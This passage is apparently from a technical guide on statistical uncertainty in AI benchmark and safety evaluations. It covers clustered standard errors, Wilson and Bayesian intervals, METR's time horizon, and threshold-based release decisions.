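Miller calculated clustered and unclustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM presents each of its mathematics problems in ten languages. The effective number of questions is the actual number divided by the square of the ratio of the clustered standard error to the unclustered one.

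| Benchmark | Questions | Sources | Clustered ÷ simple standard error | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its scores are only as precise as if it had about a third as many as RACE-H. DROP has far more questions per passage, and scores on questions about the same passage also seem to be more strongly related.

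ρ can vary widely between benchmarks. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), which tests recommendations for industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, ρ averaged 0.90, so the design effect was about 40 and the thousands of questions gave only about as much information as 130 independent ones. Allowing for this raised the margin of error at a score of 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, and the benchmark could no longer separate three leading models.

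In *OpenGameEval* (2026), by contrast, 84 programming tasks share 11 game environments, yet ρ averaged zero across 13 models and clustered standard errors were only 1.06 times the simple ones. Sharing an environment therefore doesn't always make agent tasks related, and the 0.3 in the running example is an illustration, not a typical value.

A correlation that looks negligible can still matter if the groups are large, because the design effect grows with the number of items per group. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) warn about this in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists. The knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro has about 859 questions per subject, so a correlation of 0.01 within subjects would give a design effect of 9.6.

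### One hundred templates or ten

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the loss directly by drawing many small tests from a large set of results. The results came from GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics questions into templates and generates many variants of each. A small model answered 20 variants of each of 250 templates, and Qiu then drew 1,000 tests of 100 problems for each of four designs. Every test had the same mix of difficulty levels and 16 answers per problem.

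| Design | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, simple interval | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 2.7 points | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 3.9 points | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 6.6 points | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 9.2 points | 0.51 | 0.85 |

The simple intervals were about 13.5 points wide in every design, even though the scores varied more than three times as much with 10 templates as with 100. The interval from the 10-template test missed the true score about half the time, and a reader would have had no warning of this.

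To see whether testers could have predicted this loss, Qiu estimated ρ from templates based on 15 of the original questions and checked the prediction on the other 85. The estimate was 0.74, which implies that the standard deviation of the 10-template design should be √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.77 times that of the 100-template design. The measured ratio was 3.52.

The textbook formula was too low because it assumes an endless supply of templates. The 100-template tests used 30 of the 40 available templates at one difficulty level and 40 of 85 at another. Drawing such a large share of the pool leaves less to chance, so those tests varied less than the formula assumed. For a single difficulty level, the corrected variance is

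Var(s̄) = (1 − G/T) σ_b²/G + (1 − m/N) σ_w²/(Gm) + σ_a²/(Gm),

where T is the number of sources in the pool and N the number of items per source in the pool. The three variances σ_b², σ_w² and σ_a² come from differences between sources, differences between items of one source, and answer randomness. The factor 1 − G/T is the finite-pool correction for sources, and it reaches zero when the test uses every source. With these corrections, the predicted ratio was 3.49.

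#### Predicting from other systems' results

SWE-bench Verified draws its software-repair tasks from 12 code repositories, and many AI systems' results on it are public. Qiu used 10 randomly chosen submissions to predict how the scores of the other 119 would vary on tests of 40 tasks. The table compares each design with 40 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark.

| Design | Predicted ratio of standard deviations | Median measured ratio | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
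|---|---|---|---|
| 8 repositories, 5 tasks each | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 4 repositories, 10 tasks each | 1.13 | 1.10 | 0.82 |
| 2 repositories, 20 tasks each | 1.27 | 1.25 | 0.53 |
| 1 repository, 40 tasks | 1.24 | 1.16 | 0.00 |

The predictions were within 3% for two or more repositories, and using three earlier submissions worked almost as well as using 10. Without the finite-pool corrections, the predictions would have been 25% to 35% too high. The first ratio is below 1 because only 10 repositories have at least five tasks, so drawing eight of them leaves little variation in which ones the test includes.

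The loss was much smaller than on GSM-Symbolic because ρ was only about 0.04. Forty tasks from two repositories still gave about as much precision as 26 random ones. Choosing repositories with equal probability also lowered the average score to 3 to 4 points below the full benchmark's, and adjusting the standard error can't correct this bias.

These predictions describe a typical submission. For two repositories, the measured ratios ranged from 1.13 to 1.37 across the middle half of submissions, mainly because ρ differed between systems.

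### Which groups count as sources

Almost any grouping of items will show some correlation within groups, so testers need a reason for choosing a particular grouping. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the answer depends on how the researchers drew the sample. If they first sampled clusters from a larger population and then sampled units within those clusters, adjusting for clustering is justified because the population contains clusters that the sample lacks.

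The choice between benchmark and generalized accuracy applies to sources as well as items. If the 12 environments in the running example stand for many others, the error bar should include the variation from which ones the testers drew. If the agent will only ever work in these 12, only the choice of tasks within them matters. When the 12 are drawn from a limited pool, the finite-pool correction applies, but only to claims about that pool. A claim about templates that nobody has written yet needs the uncorrected formula.

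*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) tests whether MMLU-Pro has enough questions to separate neighbouring models among the top ten, and shows how much the choice of question groups can change the conclusion. Treating questions as unrelated left four of the nine pairs unresolved, as did grouping them at random. Splitting each of the 14 subjects in half and using the halves as groups left five unresolved. Grouping questions by difficulty left all nine unresolved, but difficulty bands are poor groups because a new version of the test would normally include easy and hard questions too.

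Qiu showed the same trap with MATH-500, a set of competition problems with no recorded sources. He divided the problems into 35 cells by subject and difficulty and drew each test from only 12 of them. Based on the design effect, the standard deviation should have been 3.14 times as large as with a fixed mix of cells, and the measured figure was 2.87. When he widened the intervals accordingly, coverage rose from 0.58 to 0.95.

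The extra variation came from changes in the mix of subjects and difficulty levels between tests. When every test had the same mix, the simple interval covered the true score 99% of the time. The design effect fits whenever a grouping explains some of the variance, so a good fit doesn't show that problems in the same cell are related because they share sources. Testers should hold the mix constant first, then measure ρ for the variation that remains between tests.

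Evaluators also need to trace each item back to its original source. The three difficulty levels of GSM-Symbolic reuse the same 100 original questions, and Qiu's first analysis used different versions of the same question to estimate ρ and to check the prediction. Similarly, if a safety suite rewrites one harmful request as a role-play, a translation and a coded message, the source of all three is the original request.

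### When there are too few sources

A clustered standard error depends on how much the sources differ, so the number of sources limits its reliability. With 12 environments, it comes from 12 values of D, and adding tasks to those environments doesn't add more values.

The cluster bootstrap, which redraws whole sources with replacement, has the same weakness. With two repositories, a redraw can produce only three different scores, and if the two repositories score alike, the interval will be narrow even if both are unusual. With one repository, every redraw is identical and the interval has zero width. As a result, the method's coverage on SWE-bench Verified fell to 0.53 and then to 0.00.

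Clustered standard errors also tend to be too small. *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (Pesaran and Xie, 2026) proves that the usual variance estimators for regressions have a relative bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/G. For a plain average with equal-sized sources, the variance estimate ΣD²/n² is too low by exactly 1/G of the true variance on average, or 8% with 12 environments. Multiplying the estimate by G/(G − 1) removes this bias. But with few sources even an unbiased estimate varies a lot, so an interval of ±1.96 standard errors will still contain the true score less than 95% of the time.

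A partial remedy is to replace 1.96 with a larger value from the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. The multiplier is 2.20 for 12 sources and 4.30 for three. For the agent tasks, this widens the clustered interval from 0.65–0.95 to 0.63–0.97. MacKinnon and colleagues consider the adjustment worthwhile but often far too small when there are few clusters.

They also reject the rule of thumb that 50 clusters are enough. Inference can be fairly reliable with 20 similar clusters and unreliable with 200 very different ones. In one simulation they cite, half the observations came from a single cluster, and tests with a nominal 5% error rate gave false positives nearly half the time, even with 201 clusters. A suite that takes half its tasks from one environment therefore has a serious problem, no matter how many other environments it includes.

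Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated grouped tests with at most 100 questions. Neither simple nor clustered intervals reached their nominal coverage on the small tests. Intervals from a Bayesian model that gives each group its own pass rate did, but the comparison favoured that model because it also generated the simulated data.

### Borrowing the correlation from earlier results

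If a test has too few sources to show how much sources differ, earlier results may supply that information. Qiu widened the simple interval by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), using the ρ from his pilot data. For the tests with fewer sources, coverage rose to between 0.93 and 0.98 on GSM-Symbolic and to 0.94 or 0.95 on SWE-bench Verified, even for tests with a single repository.

The right multiplier for the simple standard error with 10 GSM-Symbolic templates is the textbook 2.77, not the measured ratio of 3.52. The simple standard error already assumes an unlimited pool, so the unusually low variation of the 100-template tests doesn't affect it. This standard error was about 3.4 points, and multiplying it by 2.77 gives 9.4, close to the actual 9.2.

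The method failed for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. Coverage was 0.85 with 20 templates and 0.76 with 10. Estimates of ρ for this measure ranged from 0.00 to 0.61 depending on which questions were in the pilot, but a larger pilot of 24 questions raised coverage only to 0.88 with 20 templates and 0.82 with 10. Qiu suggests that the formula may also omit features of the test design that matter more for pass@16. This failure matters for safety testing because an attacker who can retry a jailbreak needs only one success.

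Borrowing also assumes that the new model's ρ is similar to that of earlier models. Qiu's results don't show that an estimate from one model works for another, because the GSM-Symbolic test used a single model and many SWE-bench submissions share software or underlying models. Safety training could easily make the assumption false. If developers train a new model to refuse a particular jailbreak template, it may refuse every variant of that template while still failing on other templates. Its ρ would then be higher than that of a predecessor whose refusals were more scattered.

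Finally, the earlier data must include enough sources. Medical researchers who randomize whole clinics or schools face the same problem when they plan a trial from a small pilot. Simpson, Lewis and colleagues (*Sample size calculations for pilot cluster-randomised controlled trial*, 2026) reviewed 170 such pilots and found a median of four clusters per arm. They note that pilot estimates of ρ are often too imprecise to be informative, and they repeat the advice not to rely on a single estimate. Qiu recommends at least 15 sources. With six questions in the pilot, his predictions for the 10-template design ranged from 38% too low to 20% too high.

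The 12 environments in the running example fall short of that. By a rough calculation, the standard error of the estimated ρ is about 0.15, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.6. Over that range, the composite's standard error runs from 0.021 to 0.036.

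## Checking whether the approximation holds, and what to use when it does not

The delta method gave the running example a 95% interval from 0.840 to 0.922. We can trust this interval only if each component score is close to normally distributed and the scoring formula stays close to its tangent over the range of likely errors. We can check both conditions at once by assuming the model's true scores are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, then adding up the probabilities of all the results whose interval would contain the true composite.

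With unrelated items and error-free grading, a rough calculation of this kind gives a coverage of about 94%. The interval lies wholly above the true composite in about 4% of evaluations and wholly below it in about 1.5%, when each figure should be 2.5%. The misses are uneven because a lucky run of passes raises the score and also lowers its estimated standard error, since p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches 1. Intervals that are too high therefore tend to be too narrow, and they make a model look safer than it is.

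Other suites do much worse than this, but most failures have a visible sign.

### Scores at or near 0 and 1

A perfect score gives a standard error of zero. In the earlier example of a 20-item test with a true pass rate of 0.95, this limited coverage to about 64%. The problem is easier to miss in a composite, because the other components still give the error bar some width.

If the model in the running example had passed all 60 agent tasks, its composite would be 0.949 with a standard error of 0.010, and the interval would run from 0.929 to 0.969. The agent tasks, which contributed 81% of the variance before, would contribute none, even though a model with a true pass rate of 0.95 passes all 60 in about one evaluation in 22.

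The same thing happens to F1. Bowyer and colleagues derive a closed form for its delta-method standard error:

SE = √( F1(1 − F1)(2 − F1) / (2TP + FP + FN) ),

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses. For the earlier monitor, with 40 correct detections, 10 false alarms and 10 misses, this gives 0.044 again. For a monitor that makes no mistakes on a small set, it gives zero.

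The approximation can fail even when the score is below 1. One sign is an interval that extends past 1, which happens when the score on n items is above n/(n + 3.84). This threshold is 0.84 for 20 items, 0.94 for 60 and 0.98 for 200. Bowyer and colleagues found intervals that collapsed to zero width and others that extended outside the range 0 to 1 on a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition.

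The number of failures is a better guide to whether the approximation holds than the number of items. In the running example, the harmful requests have 200 items and about 10 expected failures, and the ordinary interval has 93% coverage. The agent tasks have less than a third as many items (60) but a similar number of expected failures (12), and coverage is almost the same, at 92%.

#### The Wilson interval

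For a single pass/fail component, the Wilson interval avoids the problem. The ordinary interval uses the standard error at the observed score. The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated at p.

After 20 passes out of 20, for example, a true rate of 0.95 would have a standard error of 0.049. The observed 1.00 is only about one standard error away, so 0.95 stays in the interval. A true rate of 0.80 would have a standard error of 0.089, which puts the observed score 2.2 standard errors away, so 0.80 drops out. Solving for the two ends gives

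( k + z²/2 ± z√( k(n − k)/n + z²/4 ) ) / (n + z²),

with k passes, n items and z = 1.96. For 20 out of 20, the interval runs from 0.839 to 1. When the true rate is 0.95, this raises coverage from 64% to 92%.

| Component | Ordinary interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 0.920 to 0.980 | 0.910 to 0.973 |
| Harmless requests answered | 0.852 to 0.948 | 0.842 to 0.938 |
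| Agent tasks completed safely | 0.699 to 0.901 | 0.682 to 0.882 |

The Wilson intervals are about as wide as the ordinary ones but sit lower, which corrects most of the lopsidedness. If the items are related, a rough fix is to use the effective numbers of passes and items. The 60 agent tasks, spread over 12 environments, gave about as much information as 27 unrelated tasks, and the Wilson interval becomes 0.62 to 0.91.

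### Curvature

The tangent leaves out the curve of the scoring formula. The next term of the Taylor expansion shows how much this matters. Let H be the table of second derivatives, which measure how quickly each slope changes, and V the covariance matrix. Then

bias ≈ ½ Σ Hₖₗ Vₖₗ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of components, including each component with itself. If the errors are normal, the variance also gains an extra term, ½ tr(HVHV), where tr means the sum of the diagonal entries.

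For a geometric mean of three independent components, the bias simplifies to

bias ≈ −(g/9) × Σ (SEₖ/cₖ)².

The sum is 0.0052 in the running example, so the measured composite is too low by 0.0005 on average, which is negligible at about 2% of its standard error.

Now replace the agent tasks with a much weaker component that has a true score of 0.10 and only 20 items.

| | Running example | With the weak component |
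|---|---|---|
| Composite | 0.881 | 0.441 |
| Delta-method standard error | 0.021 | 0.099 |
| Second-order bias | −0.0005 | −0.022 |
| Bias as a share of the standard error | 2% | 22% |
| Extra variance from the second-order term | 0.1% | 10% |
| Chance that the composite is zero | almost none | 12% |

A bias of 22% of the standard error would by itself lower coverage by less than one percentage point. It matters mainly because it suggests that the tangent fits badly. Under the exact probabilities for the weak component, the measured composite averages 0.392, so the true bias is −0.048, more than twice the second-order estimate. The measured composite's standard deviation is 0.163, compared with the delta method's 0.099. The delta-method interval covers the true composite about 84% of the time.

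The second-order terms can therefore show that the approximation is failing, but they can't correct it. They describe a gentle curve near the true score, whereas the cube root drops steeply as a component approaches zero, and this component scores exactly zero in one evaluation in eight.

One can check the approximation without second derivatives by moving the most influential component up and down by 1.96 standard errors, recalculating the composite, and comparing the results with the tangent. For the agent tasks in the running example, the two agree to within 0.002. For the weak component, the downward step gives an impossible negative score.

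### A flat tangent

Some composites penalise a squared gap between groups. Suppose a model refuses 92% of 200 harmful requests in one language and 88% of 200 in another. The gap is 0.04 with a standard error of 0.030, and the squared gap is 0.0016. The derivative of the squared gap is twice the gap, so the delta-method standard error is 2 × 0.04 × 0.030 = 0.0024, and the interval runs from −0.0031 to 0.0063.

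A squared gap can't be negative, so the interval's negative lower end is a sign that something is wrong. The estimate is also biased upward, because chance differences add to a squared gap on average. The second-order bias is exactly the variance of the gap, 0.0009, which is more than half of the measured 0.0016.

Coverage depends on the true gap between the two rates. If there is no gap, the interval nearly always contains zero and is needlessly wide. If the gap is 1.5 standard errors, coverage falls to about 86%, because the measured gap is sometimes close to zero by chance and the interval then shrinks to almost nothing.

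The remedy is to calculate the interval for the gap before squaring. That interval runs from −0.019 to 0.099 and includes zero, so the squared gap lies between 0 and 0.0097. The upper end is about 50% higher than the delta method's. Testers should use this method whenever the gap is less than about three standard errors.

### Minimum scores and ties

Some suites report the lowest component score as the composite, so that strength in one area can't hide weakness in another. The composite's slope is 1 for the lowest component and 0 for the rest, so the delta method gives it the lowest component's error bar. This works if one component is clearly the weakest. If several are tied for lowest, a small change in their scores can switch which one has slope 1, so the composite has no single gradient and the delta method doesn't apply.

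If ten components each have 50 items and a true score of 0.90, the true minimum is also 0.90, but the lowest measured score is usually below that by chance. The average measured minimum is 0.835 under a normal approximation and 0.831 under the exact binomial calculation.

The interval is also too wide. At a score of 0.83, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.053, but the measured minimum has a standard deviation of only 0.030. The extra width partly offsets the bias, so the interval contains 0.90 in 91% of evaluations. Nearly all the intervals that miss 0.90 fall below it, which makes this composite look worse than it is.

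Adding test items doesn't fix the problem, because quadrupling their number halves both the bias and the standard error, leaving the interval just as off-centre relative to its width. The sign of this problem is a gap between the two lowest components that is small compared with the standard error of their difference.

A safe alternative is to use a higher confidence level for each component's interval. With ten independent components, 99.5% intervals all contain their true scores in about 95% of evaluations, because 0.995¹⁰ is about 0.95. When they do, the true minimum lies between the lowest lower end and the lowest upper end. This interval can be wider than necessary, but it remains valid when components tie.

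### Coverage in simulations

Bowyer and colleagues argue that evaluators should stop using the normal approximation on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. To check it on single pass/fail scores, they drew 100 true pass rates at random between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. Even with 100 items, the normal approximation's 95% interval covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every size. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, never had coverage below 95% but was wider than necessary.

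Arawjo ran a harder test for his software package evalstats. He used twelve fixed pass rates from 0.02 to 0.98, seven of them at most 0.10 or at least 0.90, and simulated 2,000 tests for each combination of pass rate and test size. He also drew small tests from large real benchmarks, treating the full benchmark's score as the true score. The t interval in the table is the ordinary interval with a multiplier slightly larger than 1.96.

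| Items | t interval, simulated | Wilson, simulated | t interval, real benchmarks | Wilson, real benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 72% | 96% | 86% | 96% |
| 30 | 84% | 96% | 92% | 96% |
| 50 | 88% | 95% | 94% | 96% |
| 80 | 90% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| 100 | 91% | 95% | 95% | 96% |

On the simulated tests, the t and Wilson intervals had almost the same average width (0.205 and 0.209). But the t intervals were often in the wrong place or had zero width. In the worst combination of pass rate and test size, they covered the true rate 17% of the time, compared with 91% for Wilson.

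With 100 items drawn from real benchmarks, the t interval performed adequately, probably because those scores were less extreme. Safety components are often designed so that a good model scores close to 1, and for those components the simulated results are the better guide.

Miller instead bases his whole method on the central limit theorem. His best argument is that one kind of standard error works for pass/fail items, partial credit, groups of related items and comparisons between models. A Wilson interval handles only one set of pass/fail items. It also gives no covariance, so testers can't use it to carry correlated errors into a composite.

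Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than it seems, because they accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of items. They don't propose an exact number at which it becomes safe. For a single small component, the coverage results support them, and the Wilson interval requires nothing extra. For a composite, Miller's approach is still a sensible starting point, because its covariance matrix can include grader errors and related items. But testers should switch methods when a component has only a handful of failures, or when the composite has a tie or a flat tangent.

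### Log and logit scales

A simple improvement is to calculate the interval on a different scale and convert the ends back. For a score between 0 and 1, the usual choice is the logit, log(g/(1 − g)), which has no upper or lower limit. The slope of the logit is 1/(g(1 − g)), so the delta method gives

SE on the logit scale = SE / (g(1 − g)).

In the running example this is 0.021/(0.881 × 0.119) = 0.20. The logit of 0.881 is 2.00, so the interval runs from 1.61 to 2.40 on the logit scale, or from 0.833 to 0.917 on the original scale. It can't extend past 1, and it extends further below the estimate than above it. By the same rough calculation as before, the interval lies wholly above the true composite in about 3% of evaluations and wholly below it in about 2%, which is closer to the intended 2.5% each.

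For items with partial credit, Arawjo recommends a logit version of the t interval. In his simulations with scores between 0 and 1, its coverage was about 95% at every size from 15 to 100 items, while the plain t interval's coverage rose from 88% to 94% over that range. The logit is undefined at exactly 0 or 1, so his software uses a Clopper–Pearson interval when the width would otherwise be zero.

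Ratios work better on a log scale. In the earlier example of two systems that answered the same 2,000 prompts, the ratio of violations was 1.45 and its interval ran from 1.04 to 1.86. Calculating the interval on the log scale gives 1.09 to 1.92. The log interval cannot include a negative ratio, and it leads to the same conclusion whichever system is the denominator.

Changing scale doesn't help with ties, and it helps little with a component whose score may be zero.

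### Drawing the components from their posteriors

Testers can also avoid the tangent altogether. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for scores that are not simple averages. A posterior is a distribution that shows how plausible each true pass rate is in light of the results. For pass/fail items:

1. For each component, draw a plausible true rate from a beta distribution with parameters passes + 1 and failures + 1.
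2. Put the drawn rates into the scoring formula.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the composites.

Adding one pass and one failure represents a uniform prior, which treats every pass rate as equally plausible before the test. Even a perfect result then leaves some doubt about the true pass rate.

For the running example, this gives an interval from about 0.829 to 0.912, slightly lower than the delta method's. The difference is much greater for the composite with the weak component. If the model fails all 20 of the weak component's items, the delta method gives no interval, while the posterior draws give about 0.10 to 0.52. If the other two scores are treated as known, using the draws raises coverage from 84% to 96%.

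The method also works for F1. Testers add one to each of the four counts (correct detections, false alarms, misses and correct rejections), draw sets of four proportions from the Dirichlet distribution with those parameters, and calculate F1 from each draw to get an interval. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that the coverage of these intervals stayed close to nominal, while bootstrap intervals fell short. They also list the delta method among those that fall short on small samples.

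Independent draws of this kind assume that the items are unrelated and that no two components share an item. Otherwise, the draws have to come from a model that includes that dependence.

### Where the bootstrap and posterior draws fail

The bootstrap has the same problem at the boundary. If a model passes all 20 items, every redraw also consists of 20 passes, so the interval has no width. In Arawjo's simulations of pass/fail tests, the ordinary bootstrap had coverage of 69% with 15 items and 91% with 100, about the same as the t interval. He advises against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items. Redrawing whole sources also fails when there are few of them, as in the tests built from one or two code repositories.

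Bayesian intervals can also contain the true pass rate less often than they should. Bowyer and colleagues drew their true pass rates from the same uniform distribution they used as the prior, which guarantees the right coverage on average but not at any particular rate. With Arawjo's fixed rates, the coverage of uniform-prior intervals averaged 95% but fell to 81% in the worst case.

The problem is worst for very safe models. After 20 passes out of 20, the middle 95% of the posterior runs from 0.839 to 0.9988. A model with a true pass rate of 0.999 passes all 20 items 98% of the time, and each time this interval excludes the true rate. When a model passes every item, testers should extend the interval to 1, as the Wilson interval does. The highest-density interval, a Bayesian alternative that Bowyer and colleagues mention, also reaches 1 in this case.

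The prior causes a more serious problem for composites. Its extra pass and failure pull every high score down, and averaging many components doesn't cancel a pull in the same direction. In a plain average of ten components, each with a true score of 0.95 and 20 items, the centre of the posterior averages 0.909, while its standard deviation is only about 0.019. The interval therefore misses the true score in most evaluations. The Jeffreys prior, which adds half a pass and half a failure instead of one of each, cuts the shift roughly in half. The delta method is the better choice in this example.

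#### Ties defeat both methods

Posterior draws and the bootstrap do especially badly with tied minimum scores. The measured minimum is already too low, and the redrawn scores add a second round of bad luck. For a redrawn minimum to exceed the true value, every tied component's redrawn score has to exceed it. In a normal approximation, this makes the coverage easy to calculate:

| Tied components | Coverage of the middle 95% of draws |
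|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 5 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.5% |

With ten tied components, a sophisticated-looking interval almost always missed the true value, while the lowest component's ordinary interval still covered it 91% of the time. These percentages don't depend on the number of items. Zheng Fang and Andres Santos proved in 2019 that the standard bootstrap fails in general where a formula has no single tangent. Their alternative estimates how the formula behaves on each side of the tie and applies that to the redrawn errors.

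Software that approximates the posterior can also fail as tests get larger. Arawjo found that Bowyer and colleagues' method for comparing two models on the same items deteriorates beyond about 125 items. The method draws candidate values from the prior and weights them by how well they fit the data. It probably deteriorates because fewer of the draws fit as the amount of data grows.

### METR's time horizon

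METR, a research non-profit, publishes a widely followed measure of AI capability that has several of these problems. METR introduced this measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

To calculate it, METR runs a system six times on each task in a suite of mostly software tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a logistic curve that predicts success from human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

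log( p/(1 − p) ) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. At p = ½ the left side is zero, so the logarithm of the horizon is h = α/β, a ratio of two fitted coefficients. The slopes are 1/β for α and −h/β for β, and the delta method gives

SE(h) = √( Var(α) + h² Var(β) − 2h Cov(α, β) ) / β.

METR uses a bootstrap instead of the delta method. It redraws families of related tasks, then tasks, then attempts, according to *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that reproduces METR's chart.

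In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (March 2026) reported that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is 1.2 doublings below the estimate and the upper end is 2.5 doublings above it. A delta-method interval for h would extend equally far in both directions, so it couldn't reproduce this asymmetry, even though h is already on a log scale.

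An invented example shows how a ratio can produce such an interval. Suppose β is 1.0 with a standard error of 0.2 and α is 3.585 with an independent standard error of 0.5, which gives a horizon of 12 hours. The delta-method interval runs from 3.7 to 39 hours. Fieller's method, which applies the idea behind the Wilson interval to ratios, keeps every value of h for which α − βh is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. This gives an interval from 4.8 to 74 hours. The upper end is so high because a slightly flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a much longer horizon.

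Few long tasks are available to determine the slope of the curve. METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, this lowered the upper end of the interval from 4.4 to 2.3 times the point estimate. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimated times for the rest.

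Newer systems were again too capable for the suite to measure well. Cotra attributes the wide interval for Opus 4.6 partly to near-saturation, meaning the system succeeds on so many tasks that few failures remain to show where its limit lies. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The title of METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

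#### What the interval leaves out

METR (2026) warns that the time horizon is not precise and points to the bootstrapped error bars. In a later research note, METR (2026) explains that these error bars cover the choice of tasks, which often changes the horizon by a factor of two in either direction, but not the choice of curve. The logistic curve is very sensitive to failures on very easy tasks, which tend to flatten it and so raise the 50% horizon. Reasonable alternative curves give lower horizons for recent models.

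Nguyen and Fithian tested the choice of curve by replacing the straight line in log₂ t with a flexible curve shared by all 26 AI systems, which predicted held-out results better. Their curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range are almost equally hard for AI systems. A small change in a system's success rate can therefore change its horizon a lot. They conclude that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

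The human times contain errors too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons, which widened the intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, probably because an error that shifts all the horizons by the same factor doesn't affect their growth rate.

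## Comparing the score with a threshold

The running example scored 0.881, above the required threshold of 0.85, but its 95% interval, from 0.840 to 0.922, includes the threshold. Sokolov and colleagues pass a model if the whole interval lies above the threshold, fail it if the whole interval lies below, and call the result undecided if the interval includes the threshold, as it does here.

An undecided result can still be some evidence that the model is good enough. A model with a true composite of exactly 0.85 would score 0.881 or more in about 7% of evaluations, so a score of 0.881 is evidence in the model's favor, but weaker than the 95% standard requires. The verdict also depends on the threshold. Sokolov and colleagues' simulated agent pipeline has an interval from 0.768 to 0.847, so it passes at 0.75 and is undecided at 0.80.

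An interval that is too narrow turns undecided cases into passes and fails. With a threshold of 0.79, for example, the chain of two credit models would pass if we assumed independence but would be undecided with the correct interval.

### One-sided limits

A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error in each direction. Someone who only wants to know whether the model is good enough can use a one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% on one side. The lower limit is then 1.645 standard errors below the score instead of 1.96:

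0.881 − 1.645 × 0.0211 = 0.846.

The conclusion stays the same, because the region above 0.846 still includes 0.85. Calculating on the logit scale gives a limit of 0.842, and allowing for the 12 environments used for the agent tasks gives 0.832.

The model failed only narrowly, though. If it had completed 49 agent tasks safely instead of 48, the one-sided limit would have been 0.854 and the two-sided limit 0.847, so it would have passed by the one-sided convention but not the two-sided one. Testers should therefore choose the convention before they see any results.

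### Who has the burden of proof

Someone eventually has to release the model or hold it back, and when the comparison is undecided, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. An undecided model is held back if the developer must show that it is safe, but released if a regulator must show that it is dangerous. The running example is undecided, so it fails the first test and passes the second on the same data.

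The table shows how often a model would pass under each rule. It uses one-sided 95% limits and assumes normal errors with a standard error of 0.0211 throughout.

| True composite | Score alone is at least 0.85 | Shown safe (lower limit above 0.85) | Not shown dangerous (upper limit not below 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | under 0.1% | 23% |
| 0.82 | 8% | 0.1% | 59% |
| 0.84 | 32% | 2% | 88% |
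| 0.85 | 50% | 5% | 95% |
| 0.88 | 92% | 41% | 99.9% |
| 0.90 | 99% | 77% | almost 100% |

Comparing only the score with the threshold passes a model with a true score of 0.84 about a third of the time. The rate approaches one half as the true score gets closer to the threshold, however many items the test has. The "shown safe" rule limits the rate to about 5%, or probably a little more, because a lucky run also shrinks the estimated standard error. However, the rule passes a model with a true score of 0.88, which is good enough, only 41% of the time.

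The two rules also give developers opposite incentives when choosing how many items to use. Suppose a developer uses a quarter of the items, which doubles the standard error. A model at 0.80 would then count as "not shown dangerous" 68% of the time instead of 23%. Under the "shown safe" rule, the same cut would lower the pass rate of a model at 0.90 from 77% to 32%. This is a strong reason to put the burden of proof on developers when they run their own tests.

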